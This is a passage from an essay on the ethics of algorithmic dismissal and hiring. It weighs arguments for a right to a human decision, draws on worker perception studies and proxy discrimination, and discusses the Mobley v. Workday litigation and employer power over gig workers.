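Susienka accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she argues that they cannot take moral responsibility because they lack self-consciousness and the vulnerability that people share. She adds that even a machine that could take such responsibility would not be in the relationship that gives rise to the duty.

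The third step is the easiest to doubt. A critic could say that respecting Daniel means using good evidence, choosing a proportionate penalty, telling him honestly what happened and letting him reply. Managers who built all this into the system would have considered him as a person, though they did so in advance and for every courier at once. Susienka would answer that responsibility can be spread among so many people that nobody feels it. This reply is persuasive if the designers never imagined a case like the one the software is handling. It is less persuasive for simple rules with modest penalties, since a fixed fine for speeding doesn't insult the driver.

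Susienka also argues that outsourcing grave decisions degrades the people who should have made them. Someone who has to apply a rule to a particular person may come to doubt the rule. A manager who has to close a long-serving courier's account over one stolen meal might well question whether the penalty is too harsh, whereas software will keep closing such accounts unless someone else questions the penalty. De Groot (2019), in *AI-infused decisions*, similarly treats dignity as mutual, so that people who deny it to others diminish their own. Susienka draws on the philosopher John Dewey's view that democracy needs citizens who feel responsible for their society. This part of her argument applies only loosely to the workplace, because managers do not govern a platform together as citizens.

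### Whether an employer is enough like a judge

Susienka's cases involve judges, doctors and citizens. She expects the decisions that most need protection to concern liberty, health and relationships, and does not list work among them.

There are good reasons to think an employer owes a worker less than a judge owes a defendant or a doctor owes a patient. A judge exercises the power of the state over someone who cannot walk away, and a doctor undertakes to act for the patient's good. An employer hires people for its own purposes, and either side can usually end the arrangement. Similarly, a customer who changes bakeries does not owe the old baker a hearing. On a purely contractual view, a platform that stops buying deliveries from a courier owes the courier only what the contract promises.

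The bakery comparison fails when one buyer provides most of a person's income. Most of the deactivated drivers in the Seattle survey needed the work to live on, while a baker hardly notices losing one customer. The platform also writes the rules, and when a driver is accused of theft, it gathers the evidence, decides whether the driver is guilty and imposes the penalty.

German law gives this comparison some support. Orwat explains that in a 2019 decision on the right to be forgotten, the Federal Constitutional Court held that fundamental rights can bind a private company almost as tightly as they bind the state if the company is similarly dominant. The case was about personal data rather than dismissal, but the court based the duty on people's dependence on the company, not on public office.

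If dependence and the power to judge create the duty, its strength varies with them. It is strongest when an employer accuses a long-serving worker with no other income of misconduct and dismisses them. A courier who signed up last week and works through three apps has a weaker claim, and a job applicant at the first screening has hardly any relationship with the employer. Unlike a doctor treating a patient, an employer may act for its own benefit when it dismisses people, as in a redundancy, provided it gives proper weight to what they lose.

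### Tasioulas's case for a right to a human decision

Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, names hiring and firing as decisions to which a right to a human decision might apply. According to *The right to human decision* (2026), the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some version of such a right.

Tasioulas distinguishes three duties that such a right could create. An employer might have to let workers opt out of automated decisions, let them appeal to a person afterwards, or not automate the decision at all, whatever workers prefer. An opt-out would let Daniel ask beforehand for a manager to decide his case, and an appeal would let him ask for a review afterwards. A ban would require a human decision in every case, but Tasioulas warns that automation bias makes it hard to distinguish assisting a decision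 from making it. A ban would therefore achieve little if managers accepted whatever the software proposed.

He develops the argument through the example of AI judges, which he concedes could be cheaper and more consistent than human judges. To show how inconsistent human judges can be, he cites two American asylum judges, one of whom admitted 5% of applicants and the other 88%. But he argues that even if AI judges one day reach equally good decisions, the process would still lack three things of value.

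One is explainability, by which he means an explanation that justifies the result. He describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. A fraud model might similarly identify thieves from the phones they tend to own, and Daniel could reasonably object to that even though it had correctly identified him.

Tasioulas also values answerability, which means that others can ask a person to justify a decision and hold that person responsible for it. Punishing an adult shows respect by treating them as responsible for what they did, which we don't do with small children. Tasioulas suggests, though only as a question, that the fullest form of this respect may require a judge who can also take responsibility. This is more an appeal to intuition than a proof.

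The last of the three is solidarity. A judge and a defendant reason about the same laws, and a judge who shows mercy can recognise that she might have been in the defendant's place. An AI could pass the same lenient sentence, but the sentence would not mean the same thing. Solidarity is weaker on a platform, where couriers have no say in the terms of service, although a low-paid reviewer may understand Daniel's bad month better than a judge would.

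Tasioulas argues that these considerations matter more when a decision seriously affects someone and requires balancing values on which reasonable people disagree. Choosing between dismissing Daniel and suspending him for a month is such a decision, unlike determining whether his location trace reached the customer's door.

### Whether software can give reasons

Respecting Daniel includes telling him why he lost his work. If he knows the reason, he can check the facts, contest them and avoid the same trouble elsewhere. By explaining, the platform also acknowledges him as someone it should justify itself to, which is a moral duty whether or not he has a legal right to an explanation.

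A message that cites only the terms of service does not give a reason. But current AI models could write Daniel a clear page about each of the four orders and answer his questions at any hour, probably more patiently than a manager would. If the duty were only to inform him, software could fulfill it.

The explanation also has to be true. A fluent account of the evidence may not describe what produced the flag, and managers rationalise their decisions too. One way to check a stated reason is to see whether the decision changes when that reason turns out to be false. If the platform tells Ines that it closed her account because she never reached three addresses, she can try to prove that the map is wrong. If she succeeds and her account stays closed, the missing location data was not the real reason. This test is easier to run on software than on managers, because an engineer can correct the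 map and score the case again.

A manager who tells Daniel that four thefts outweigh his good record commits herself to treating similar couriers the same way. He can ask her whether that is fair, and she might change her mind. Software can answer the same question, but it cannot commit to a reason by itself, because its answer binds nobody unless the platform agrees to act on it.

An employer can adopt reasons that software has drafted, just as it can sign a letter that its lawyer wrote. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan for unemployment claims that shows how demanding this is. An AI tool analyses hearing transcripts and documents and recommends approving, denying or modifying a claim. A human referee signs the decision if they agree. If they disagree, they revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy. The plan aims to cut the time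 per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee cannot read a long transcript in five minutes, even though checking an argument is faster than writing one, and only disagreement triggers an investigation. The signature is therefore weak evidence that the reasons are the referee's own.

Huq doubts that the duty to give reasons supports requiring a human decision. Public authorities often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that machine decisions have reasons, which people supplied when they chose the data and the goal. But those reasons justify the general design. They might explain why three complaints in a week trigger a flag, but not why three complaints should count against Ines, whose customers all live in the same new building.

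De Groot draws a useful comparison with medicine, where doctors moved from "doctor knows best" to informed consent and now must tell patients the limits of their knowledge. A platform that followed this example would tell Ines that it had relied on a map it had not checked.

### Huq's objections

Huq rejects every justification he considers for a right to a human decision, although Susienka lists him among its advocates. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up Huq's alternative as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

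He thinks dignity is too vague to settle the matter, and cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five senses. Susienka largely avoids this objection by specifying recognition respect. His claim that human decisions can be humiliating is harder for her to answer. An official may rank someone in a hurry, hear about their failings and take a dislike to them, whereas a machine is impersonal. A person who has been looked down on by welfare staff might well find software more dignified.

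Huq suggests that the wish to deal with a person may be only a habit that our children will not share. But many forms of respect depend on custom. Ending a marriage by text message is insulting because of what people now take it to mean, and it is insulting today even if people in the next century will not mind it. If respect in dismissal depends on custom in the same way, employers have a real duty to involve a person when they dismiss someone, though that duty may not last.

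He also denies that the hope of mercy can support a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. That reason is not enough. Employees have no right to a pay rise either, but they can reasonably expect that someone with the power to grant one will consider the request.

He also argues that a hearing is pointless when a fixed rule determines the outcome. If the rule is that four undelivered orders mean closure, nothing Daniel says about his circumstances can matter. That may be right for an official who has to apply a law, but the platform wrote its own terms and can make an exception whenever it likes.

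Huq's remaining objections are about error. After the US Supreme Court stopped treating federal sentencing guidelines as binding in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply and almost doubled in some places. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk assessments less accurate. Huq also expects appeals to come from people with money and education, whether or not their complaints are justified. These objections don't answer Daniel's complaint, because it wasn't about accuracy, but they do suggest that meeting it could lead to more errors.

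Huq's conclusion is narrower than his paper's title suggests. He discusses only decisions by the state, and he would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element and from evaluating employees when no good measure of their performance exists. On his view, software should not decide whether a missing €12 meal justifies dismissing someone. His reason was that machines could not make moral judgements. Current AI models can weigh a clean record against a small theft and argue for a conclusion, so that reason is weaker than it was in 2020. Susienka's objection would still apply, no matter how good the model's argument was.

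Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. Such a decision uses sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality. This right would have protected Ines, because a platform that maintained its maps would not have flagged her, but it would give Daniel nothing he did not already have.

### Indifferent managers and workers who prefer machines

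A manager with sixty files to clear before lunch can close Daniel's account without thinking about him. Under Susienka's argument, this is also wrong, because the decision requires a certain kind of attention that a person can give but often does not.

Tasioulas answers that we can at least sensibly hope for explanation, answerability and solidarity from people, but not from AI. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, likewise argue that people who want to replace flawed humans overlook the emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. But that hope does little for a courier whose manager ignored him. An employer has a reason to give managers enough time, but if it refuses, respect is no reason to prefer them to software, and it may as well use whichever makes fewer mistakes.

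Some workers would rather deal with a machine. When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose their interviewer, most chose the machine. But Tasioulas reports that criminal offenders told the psychologist Mandeep Dhami they wanted a human judge, even knowing that the judge might make more errors. Susienka would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, and mentions that those whom a biased legal system has treated badly might prefer one.

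This seems right, because the platform owes the duty to the worker, and the worker can waive it. But the worker must have a real choice. Ticking a box to open an account does not count if there is no other way to get work, and few people think about dismissal on the day they join. The platform could ask when it flags a courier, and make sure neither answer puts the courier at a disadvantage.

### Who answers for an automated dismissal

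Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control. Matthias argued that if a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, its maker and operator may both be unable to foresee or control what it does, so it may be unfair to blame anyone for some of the harm it causes.

An obvious reply is that the employer is always responsible, because it chose the software, profits from it and can switch it off. The platform could not have foreseen that the software would flag Ines, but if it knows the software's error rate, it can predict roughly how many similar cases there will be each year. Similarly, a factory owner who knows that a machine injures two workers a year is still to blame for those injuries, even if nobody could have predicted which workers would be hurt.

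This reply works for the company but gives Daniel no one to talk to. One team trained the model, another chose the score at which an account closes, an outside firm supplied the map, and a director approved automatic closure. None of them made a decision about Daniel. The company could even pay him compensation when no one could justify what it did. Tasioulas contrasts this distant and diffuse responsibility with that of a judge who takes responsibility for a particular case. Susienka goes further and argues that something is missing even when the decision is correct and everyone knows whom to blame.

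In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that responsibility gaps can sometimes be welcome. He considers choices in which every option sacrifices something morally important. People who make such choices can suffer guilt and blame whatever they do, and delegating some of these choices to machines might spare them this. Suppose a manager has to lay off one of two equally good couriers, both with young children. Danaher would count her distress as a harm worth reducing. Susienka holds that a life-changing decision about another person should affect whoever makes it, and that the worker has a claim to a decision-maker who feels how serious it is.

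Danaher's argument has some force in a case like this, but it applies to few dismissals. Deciding about Daniel is unpleasant but not tragic. Even with the two couriers, the manager could draw lots to avoid choosing between them herself. She could explain to both of them why she did so, and she would still be accountable for using that method.

Naming someone to answer for each case creates a different danger, because the human operator nearest to an automated system may be blamed for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 study for the Council of Europe, which Susienka quotes, Karen Yeung warns that people in the loop could become largely symbolic figures whose main function is to take the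 blame.

The reviewer who approves almost everything is in this position. If a newspaper reported how many innocent couriers had lost their accounts, the platform could dismiss her for carelessness and announce that it had fixed the problem. But if it had given her two minutes per file and criticised her whenever she reversed a flag, she would bear some responsibility for the closures she signed, and the people who set her workload would bear more. A reviewer can fairly answer for a decision only if she had the evidence, time and authority to refuse it. Someone more senior has to answer for the threshold and workload.

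### How workers judge human and AI decisions

In *AI Decision Making with Dignity*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) tested whether people feel less respected when AI makes decisions about them. They recruited 638 North Americans online and kept the 446 who passed all the attention checks. Participants imagined working for a fictional firm and each read up to three of 24 short scenarios, which covered hiring, training, work allocation, performance management, promotion and firing. In each scenario, either a manager or an AI algorithm decided for or against the worker. Participants then rated how respectfully the firm had treated them, how much they trusted the decision, how dehumanising it felt and whether the decision-maker was suited to the role.

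Participants generally felt that human decision-makers treated them with more respect. They also gave better ratings when the decision went their way, and on some measures they preferred a favourable decision by AI to an unfavourable one by a manager. Losing a job is much worse than missing a training course, but average ratings did not differ significantly between the six types of decision, perhaps because nobody in the study had anything to lose.

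A later project led by Choi Sungwoo at the Chinese University of Hong Kong supports the same conclusion. HRD's *AI-driven HR decisions make employees feel dehumanised, study finds* describes three online experiments with nearly 700 participants, who compared human and AI decisions about promotions and performance reviews. When AI decided, participants reported less commitment to the organisation, a stronger intention to leave and more desire to retaliate. Choi expects the effect to be much smaller if AI only assists a human decision-maker.

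A utilitarian would count these feelings as harms, but they do not settle whether AI decisions are in fact disrespectful. People rate the same decision-maker as more respectful after good news, yet a manager who promotes a worker without reading their file has not shown more respect than one who rejects a worker after careful thought. Feelings also depend on what people know. If software closed Daniel's account and sent him a warm letter signed with a manager's name, he might feel respected because the platform had deceived him. An employer that cared only about the ratings could improve them by sending better letters, without changing how it makes decisions.

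The studies are still relevant to the moral argument because respect may depend partly on custom, and they are evidence of what an automated decision currently means to the people who receive it. In North America at the start of this decade, people seem to have taken such a decision to mean that the employer regarded them as less than fully human.

### What the argument demands

Respect gives an employer reason to keep a person involved in decisions that end or seriously threaten someone's livelihood, particularly when they involve an accusation or a judgement about what the worker deserves. These include dismissal, permanent deactivation and final warnings, but not normally the setting of next week's shifts. The argument is weak for the early screening of job applicants, although an employer should be honest with them about its use of software. It is stronger for applicants who reach a final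 interview.

The duty applies to the guilty as well as the innocent, so the platform cannot limit human attention to doubtful flags. When only 2% of flags are wrong, reviewing every closure loses €76 per case, and defenders of the duty have to accept some such loss. But €196 of the cost of each review comes from managers mistakenly clearing thieves, and respecting Daniel does not require clearing him. Without those mistakes, reviewing every case would gain €120 per flag.

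The duty also allows software to suspend a dangerous driver immediately, as long as a person makes the lasting decision soon afterwards.

That person should read the evidence and the worker's reply before the account closes for good, consider how closure would affect the worker, and be free to choose a lighter penalty. Human approval can meet this standard if the manager could explain the decision in her own words without looking at the software's summary. Review on request is weaker because workers who are ashamed, or who admit the facts, may never ask for it. Daniel does not dispute that he took the meals, but he might want to explain why, or discuss whether a month's suspension would be enough.

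The explanation should identify the four orders, the evidence for each and the rule he broke, and give the platform's reason for closing his account instead of imposing a lighter penalty. Software can draft it, but a manager with the power to change the decision should sign it and be willing to talk to him. If Ines received a letter like this before her account closed, it would list three addresses in the same building, and she could tell the manager where the entrance is.

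## Testing for discrimination, unfair procedure and arbitrary power

A platform could explain itself carefully to every courier it dismisses and still treat couriers unjustly. It might dismiss mostly couriers from one ethnic group, or apply a rule that no courier can challenge. To detect such injustice, an employer has to look beyond how it treated Daniel or Ines individually. It has to look for harm that falls unfairly on some groups, workers who lose out because of what other people did, unfair procedures, and power without an effective check. Adding a person to the process helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

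### How a long commute can stand in for race

Proxy discrimination occurs when a decision relies on a seemingly neutral fact that varies with race, sex or another characteristic that discrimination law protects, and so puts one group at a disadvantage. Capasso, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *On the Right to Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of software that uses the distance between home and office to predict how long an applicant would stay in a job. It can disadvantage one racial group without any information about race, in five steps:

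1. An employer wants staff who stay, so it gives a developer the records of everyone it has hired in the past ten years.
2. In those records, people with long commutes tended to leave sooner.
3. The model learns to take points off for distance.
4. Because of past segregation, Black applicants in this city live further from the office on average, so they lose more points on average.
5. The employer interviews only people above a certain score, and fewer Black applicants reach it.

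Suppose 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people apply, and 200 of the white applicants and 600 of the Black applicants live far away. The software shortlists 30% of those who live nearby and 10% of those who live far away, whatever their race. The shortlist contains 260 white applicants and 180 Black applicants.

None of the 2,000 files contains a mistake. A recruiter who opens the file of a Black applicant with a 90-minute journey sees a plausible reason for the low score, and a white applicant from the same street would have received the same score. She would have to count applicants by race to notice the gap in shortlisting rates. Statisticians often treat a gap as more than chance once it reaches two standard deviations, or about twice the gap that chance alone typically produces. At these shortlisting rates, she would need about 430 files, and a record of each applicant's race, to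 reach that threshold.

Some discrimination can be seen in single cases. Computer Weekly's *How algorithmic automation could manage workers ethically* describes platforms that suspended workers because facial recognition software wrongly concluded that someone else was using their account, and that then refused a human review. Such software tends to be less accurate for people with darker skin, and 94% of the private hire drivers registered with London's transport authority are from ethnic minorities. A reviewer could resolve one of these cases by comparing two photographs. This works because the software got a fact wrong, which did not happen in the commuting example. But if drivers with darker skin have to prove who they are more often than others, they carry an unequal burden even if the reviewer clears them every time.

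Deleting the commute from the hiring model may not close the gap, because other data can carry the same information. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down CVs that mentioned all-women's colleges. Capasso and colleagues add that gaps in employment can put women at a disadvantage, since women more often leave work to care for others. They also say that recruiters and software may favour a self-promoting writing style that is more common in male-dominated workplaces. Developers can try to correct a model by changing the data it learns from, the way it learns or the scores it produces. But Capasso and colleagues argue that these techniques are not enough, because deciding what counts as a proxy requires understanding the workplace and the people in it.

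The employer also has to decide whether a slightly better prediction of who will stay justifies a gap of 80 people on the shortlist, and whether it could run a shuttle bus instead. These choices call for aggregate oversight, by someone who sees the totals and can change the model. Requiring a recruiter to approve each rejection would not provide this, even if she read every file carefully.

Checking for discrimination requires information that many employers would rather not hold. Antony Heljula, a data scientist quoted by Computer Weekly, suggests building a second model that deliberately uses characteristics such as race to look for bias in earlier decisions, whether people or software made them. An employer that never records race cannot find out whether Black applicants do worse, even if it can truthfully say that its software ignores race.

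Recruiters also discriminate, and they are harder to test than software. An engineer can have the software score the same 2,000 files again with different addresses, but a recruiter would remember the files or guess the purpose of the test. Being easier to test is an advantage only if someone runs the test and acts on the result.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are considering how much an employer's use of human recruiters affects a claim of this kind. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports his allegation that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and that all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college,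 and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race.

A hundred rejections are little proof of discrimination by themselves. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Among so many applicants, some would be rejected a hundred times without any discrimination, so the case depends on what happened to large groups of applicants.

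Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She let the case continue under disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025, her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim. Workday had argued that it does not recommend or screen out applicants. Lin answered in the order that even if the system cannot reject anyone without the employer's participation, it can still take part in the decision. She also held that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question they all share, however much weight particular employers give its recommendations.

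This reasoning is also right as a matter of justice. If a ranking puts older applicants lower than they deserve, they have competed on unequal terms before a recruiter opens the list. A recruiter could correct for the bias only if she knew about it, and she would learn about it from the totals. Workday nevertheless relies on the human role in its public defence, saying in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that customers keep full control of their hiring and that its tools have "human oversight at their core".

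The dispute has since widened. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens people out by "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes that could include millions of people. Statistics in that request show gaps in rejections of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women, according to lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. The plaintiffs add that many rejections arrived at night or at weekends, which suggests nobody had read the applications, although an employer can schedule an email after a person has decided.

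A disparity of eighteen standard deviations is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be a small gap if the groups are large enough. If half a million people in each group applied and employers rejected about nine in ten, a gap of roughly one percentage point would be enough. That gap would still mean about 5,000 fewer people getting a place. The figure also does not show what caused the gap.

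Workday replied on 10 November 2026 in two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. It opposes the classes and asks Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two different companies built the three features at issue, each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

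The comparison between employers is too imprecise to be strong evidence. Similar rejection rates with and without the software would suggest that something else caused the gap. But when employers make one offer for every 13 applications, nearly all applicants report rejection or silence from nearly every employer, so these reports could not reveal a difference of a few percentage points. Workday's stronger argument may be that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. Age discrimination is hard to prove against an employer or vendor that has no age data, even if it has discriminated.

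According to HR Dive, Workday has also argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin has scheduled a hearing on both November filings for 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). But each would need statistics about thousands of other applicants and would have to pay for them alone.

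### Judging someone by other people's cases

Even if the fraud software on the delivery platform treats every group of couriers alike, it still judges each courier by a rule that developers derived from other couriers' cases. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that this conflicts with individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this idea. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms in courts rely on facts about populations, whereas the law's claim to authority has traditionally rested on careful evaluation of the individual.

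Treating workers fairly might require a person's judgement. For example, a courier named Daniel marked four orders as delivered and ate them. Another courier was carrying four orders when she saw a car hit a cyclist. She stayed with him until the ambulance came, and marked the orders as delivered because the app penalises couriers who cancel. A model that uses only locations, order records and complaints may give the two couriers the same score, though they deserve different treatment. The developer could add a field for roadside emergencies, but the next unusual case will involve something else, so someone has to be able to notice when a relevant fact is missing.

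But Huq's reply that human judgement also relies on generalisations applies here too. If a manager believes the second courier, she is drawing on what she has learned from other cases about accidents and how people talk when they lie. So if individual justice is taken literally, neither managers nor software can achieve it.

A weaker version of the idea survives this objection. Whoever decides should be open to any relevant fact, including one that nobody anticipated. A manager can meet this requirement, unlike a conventional scoring model. But current AI models can read the second courier's message and recognise that an emergency matters even if no developer mentioned emergencies. A person is therefore no longer needed to notice the difference. Granting an exception because of it still affects what the platform owes the next courier who stops to help someone, so a platform that lets a model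 grant exceptions also lets it make policy.

A manager who can consider any fact about a courier, such as his having helped a cyclist, may also be influenced by his accent or his resemblance to her brother. She may more readily believe stories from people like herself. Individual justice can then produce the unequal treatment of groups that the first test is meant to detect. Reviewers should write down the difference that justified each exception, and someone should check who receives the exceptions.

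### Consistency, voice, correction and appeal

Procedural justice is fairness in how an employer makes a decision, not in what it decides. Research on organisations often judges it by six criteria, which *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) applies to algorithms. Under these criteria, a fair procedure is consistent, accurate and ethical, keeps out the decision-maker's bias, represents the people it affects, and lets them have errors corrected.

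There is a strong case that software treats workers more consistently than managers do. James Farrar, who directs the non-profit Worker Info Exchange, told Computer Weekly that drivers at older taxi firms all paid the same fee, but some were "fed" and others "starved". Dispatchers gave their favourites the best jobs, and some demanded bribes. Farrar recalls cheering when he heard, in a session for new Uber drivers, that algorithms would replace dispatchers. Anyone who wants managers to have more discretion over workers has to explain how they would prevent this kind of favouritism and bribery by people.

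Consistent software also repeats its mistakes, so correcting an error takes more than reopening Ines's account. Reviewers also need to be able to report faults to the people who maintain the map, or the same mistake will recur.

Voice means workers can give evidence and answer an accusation before someone who can change the result. A chatbot that thanks Ines for her message and closes the case gives her no voice. If the software compared her photographs with the building plan and restored her account, it would give her more of a hearing than a manager who skimmed the file. A factual dispute like this doesn't strictly need a person. But if Ines argues that three complaints should never be enough to close an account, she is challenging the rule. Only someone with authority over the rule can give her a real answer, and neither the software nor a junior reviewer has that authority.

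An appeal needs a decision-maker who is not committed to the first decision, so rerunning the same model on the same data is not an appeal, and neither is asking the manager who closed the account to reconsider. A different model could count as a second opinion on the facts, but if the platform chose that model, it will not reassure couriers who doubt that the platform wants to hear them.

### How fair people think these decisions are

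A consistent procedure may still strike workers as unfair. *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports five experiments on this. In the first, 199 American adults recruited online read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, with the workers chosen either by division managers or by an algorithm. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the managers' decisions at 4.92 for fairness and the algorithm's at 4.21. This gap was no bigger for layoffs than for promotions. Participants thought the algorithm had considered more factors than the managers but had taken less account of qualities such as leadership and potential.

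The largest experiment involved 1,654 employees of a private university. They read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts, run by either a human resources team or an algorithm. Those who read about the team gave an average rating of 3.52, and those who read about the algorithm gave 3.35, both below the middle of the scale. The difference is small. If someone picked one employee from each group at random, the one who had read about the team would give the higher rating only about 53% of the time. The criteria made more difference than whether a team or an algorithm applied them. Processes that considered leadership, attitudes and potential for growth averaged 3.58, and those that considered profitability, hours and project completion averaged 3.30.

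Newman and colleagues then tested processes that combined people and software, using a story about annual bonuses. The 189 participants rated a process as less fair when an algorithm set the bonuses, even if the human resources team could afterwards adjust them by up to 10%. They rated it fairer when the team decided first and could consult an algorithm. This suggests that adding a person with little power at the end will not make a process seem much fairer to workers. We cannot infer from this result how they would regard a reviewer who could reject the software's proposal completely.

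The gap remained in a further experiment, even though the 197 students knew exactly what went into the review. An algorithm or a manager reviewed employees' sales, customer surveys, overtime, help to colleagues, and a video in which employees explained their year. The students rated the manager at 4.35 and the algorithm at 3.87. They suspected that the algorithm would reduce employees to numbers without accounting for how the facts fitted together.

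Later findings are more mixed. In Bankins and colleagues' study, people sometimes cared more about getting a favourable result than about who made the decision, and most job applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's study chose the AI interviewer. Most participants in Newman and colleagues' experiments judged a short description of a process they had not been through themselves. Their main complaint was that automated tools dealt poorly with context, and current AI models are much better at this than the tools of 2020.

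These ratings matter to an employer that wants to keep its staff, and the university employees reported less commitment to an organisation that would use the algorithm. But an unfair procedure can seem fair. Participants who preferred the division managers could not know whether those managers had favourites, and a taxi driver who had been denied work would probably have given them a lower score.

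### Power that depends on the employer's goodwill

The starved driver was also subject to a dispatcher who could decide how much he earned and answered to nobody for it. Political philosophers call this domination, meaning subjection to power that someone can use at will without an effective check. Domination does not require cruelty, because even a driver with a generous dispatcher earns well only while the dispatcher stays generous, and so has good reason to try to please the dispatcher.

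Software that assigns jobs by a fixed rule ends this dependence on one person's mood. But drivers then depend on a distant company instead of a local boss they could see. The company can change the rule for everyone overnight, and drivers may learn about the change only from their earnings.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Private Government* (2017) that employers hold arbitrary power over their workers. Like a government, a firm gives orders and punishes people who disobey, but most workers in the United States have no say in how their firm is run and can be dismissed for almost any reason. Anderson compares the usual reply, that workers are free to leave, to saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. The comparison is too strong for a courier who works through several apps, but much fairer for one who depends on a single platform.

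James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad apply the idea to ride-hailing and food delivery in *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy* (2022). They argue that a company's owners and managers can use algorithms they control to keep dominating its workers. If so, appointing a manager to oversee the software would leave the same people in charge.

Suppose the platform hires a conscientious reviewer who reads every proposed closure. The platform can halve the time she has for each file, criticise her for reversing too many flags, or abolish her job next quarter. Couriers have her protection only while it suits the platform, like the driver with the generous dispatcher. Her work may prevent much harm and give Daniel the hearing he is owed, but it does not by itself limit what the platform can do.

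A reviewer on the employer's payroll can still act as a check on the employer, just as judges paid by governments can rule against those governments. The platform could reduce its power over couriers by promising them a review in their contracts, publishing the grounds for closing accounts and giving up the power to dismiss reviewers for their decisions. But these commitments limit the platform only if someone, such as a court or a union, can enforce them, so even a good internal check depends partly on an external one.

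Research in warehouses gives some support to this view. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports a two-year study of workers' experiences in Amazon's fulfilment centres, including interviews with 16 workers. Handheld devices and barcodes on products and badges track each person's work against a required rate. Workers sometimes need a human manager to resolve differences between the recorded work and the work they actually did, so they depend on the manager as well as the system. They respond with what they call "tricks" for getting around the tracking. The interviews show that workers can feel powerless under software even when a human manager is nearby, though 16 interviews cannot show how common this is.

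Outside checks take power away from the employer more directly. When Australia's Fair Work Commission ordered Uber to reinstate a driver accused of dangerous driving, Uber could appeal the decision but not overrule it. Workers can also act together, for example by pooling their data through a union to find patterns that none of them could see alone. However, these outside bodies vary in how independent they are of the employer. Uber, for example, has partly funded the Independent Drivers Guild in New York.

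These checks need people with authority over the system, which is different from involving a person in every decision. If couriers' representatives could veto a lower threshold for closing accounts, the platform would have less power over every courier, even if nobody read Ines's file. But a tribunal may take months to reach a case, and Ines's rent is due sooner. An employer's own reviewer can act within a day. Internal review is therefore still useful despite the argument from power, but an employer should not present it to workers as independent.

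Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that people who judge others should be liable to the same kind of judgement. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, but a machine never could be, however accurate it is. Their argument mainly concerns criminal trials, where citizens judge one another as equals.

If this argument applies to work at all, it gives only modest support to the ordinary reviewer. The platform's managers can lose their jobs, but a fraud model will not flag them for a missing meal. A panel that included other couriers would fit the argument much better. Couriers would know how often the map is wrong and how long it takes to find a door in a new building. They might also be harsher than a manager, since thieves damage the reputation of honest couriers, and in a quiet month each closure leaves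 more orders for the rest. A panel member who stands to gain from a closure should not decide it.

### When many employers use the same software

Workers' freedom to leave restrains an employer only if other employers judge those workers independently. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one firm does not usually wrong anyone, because a good applicant rejected over a meaningless quirk in the firm's software can apply elsewhere. The moral problem, they argue, arises when the same software, or different software trained on the same data, makes the same arbitrary decision about that person everywhere.

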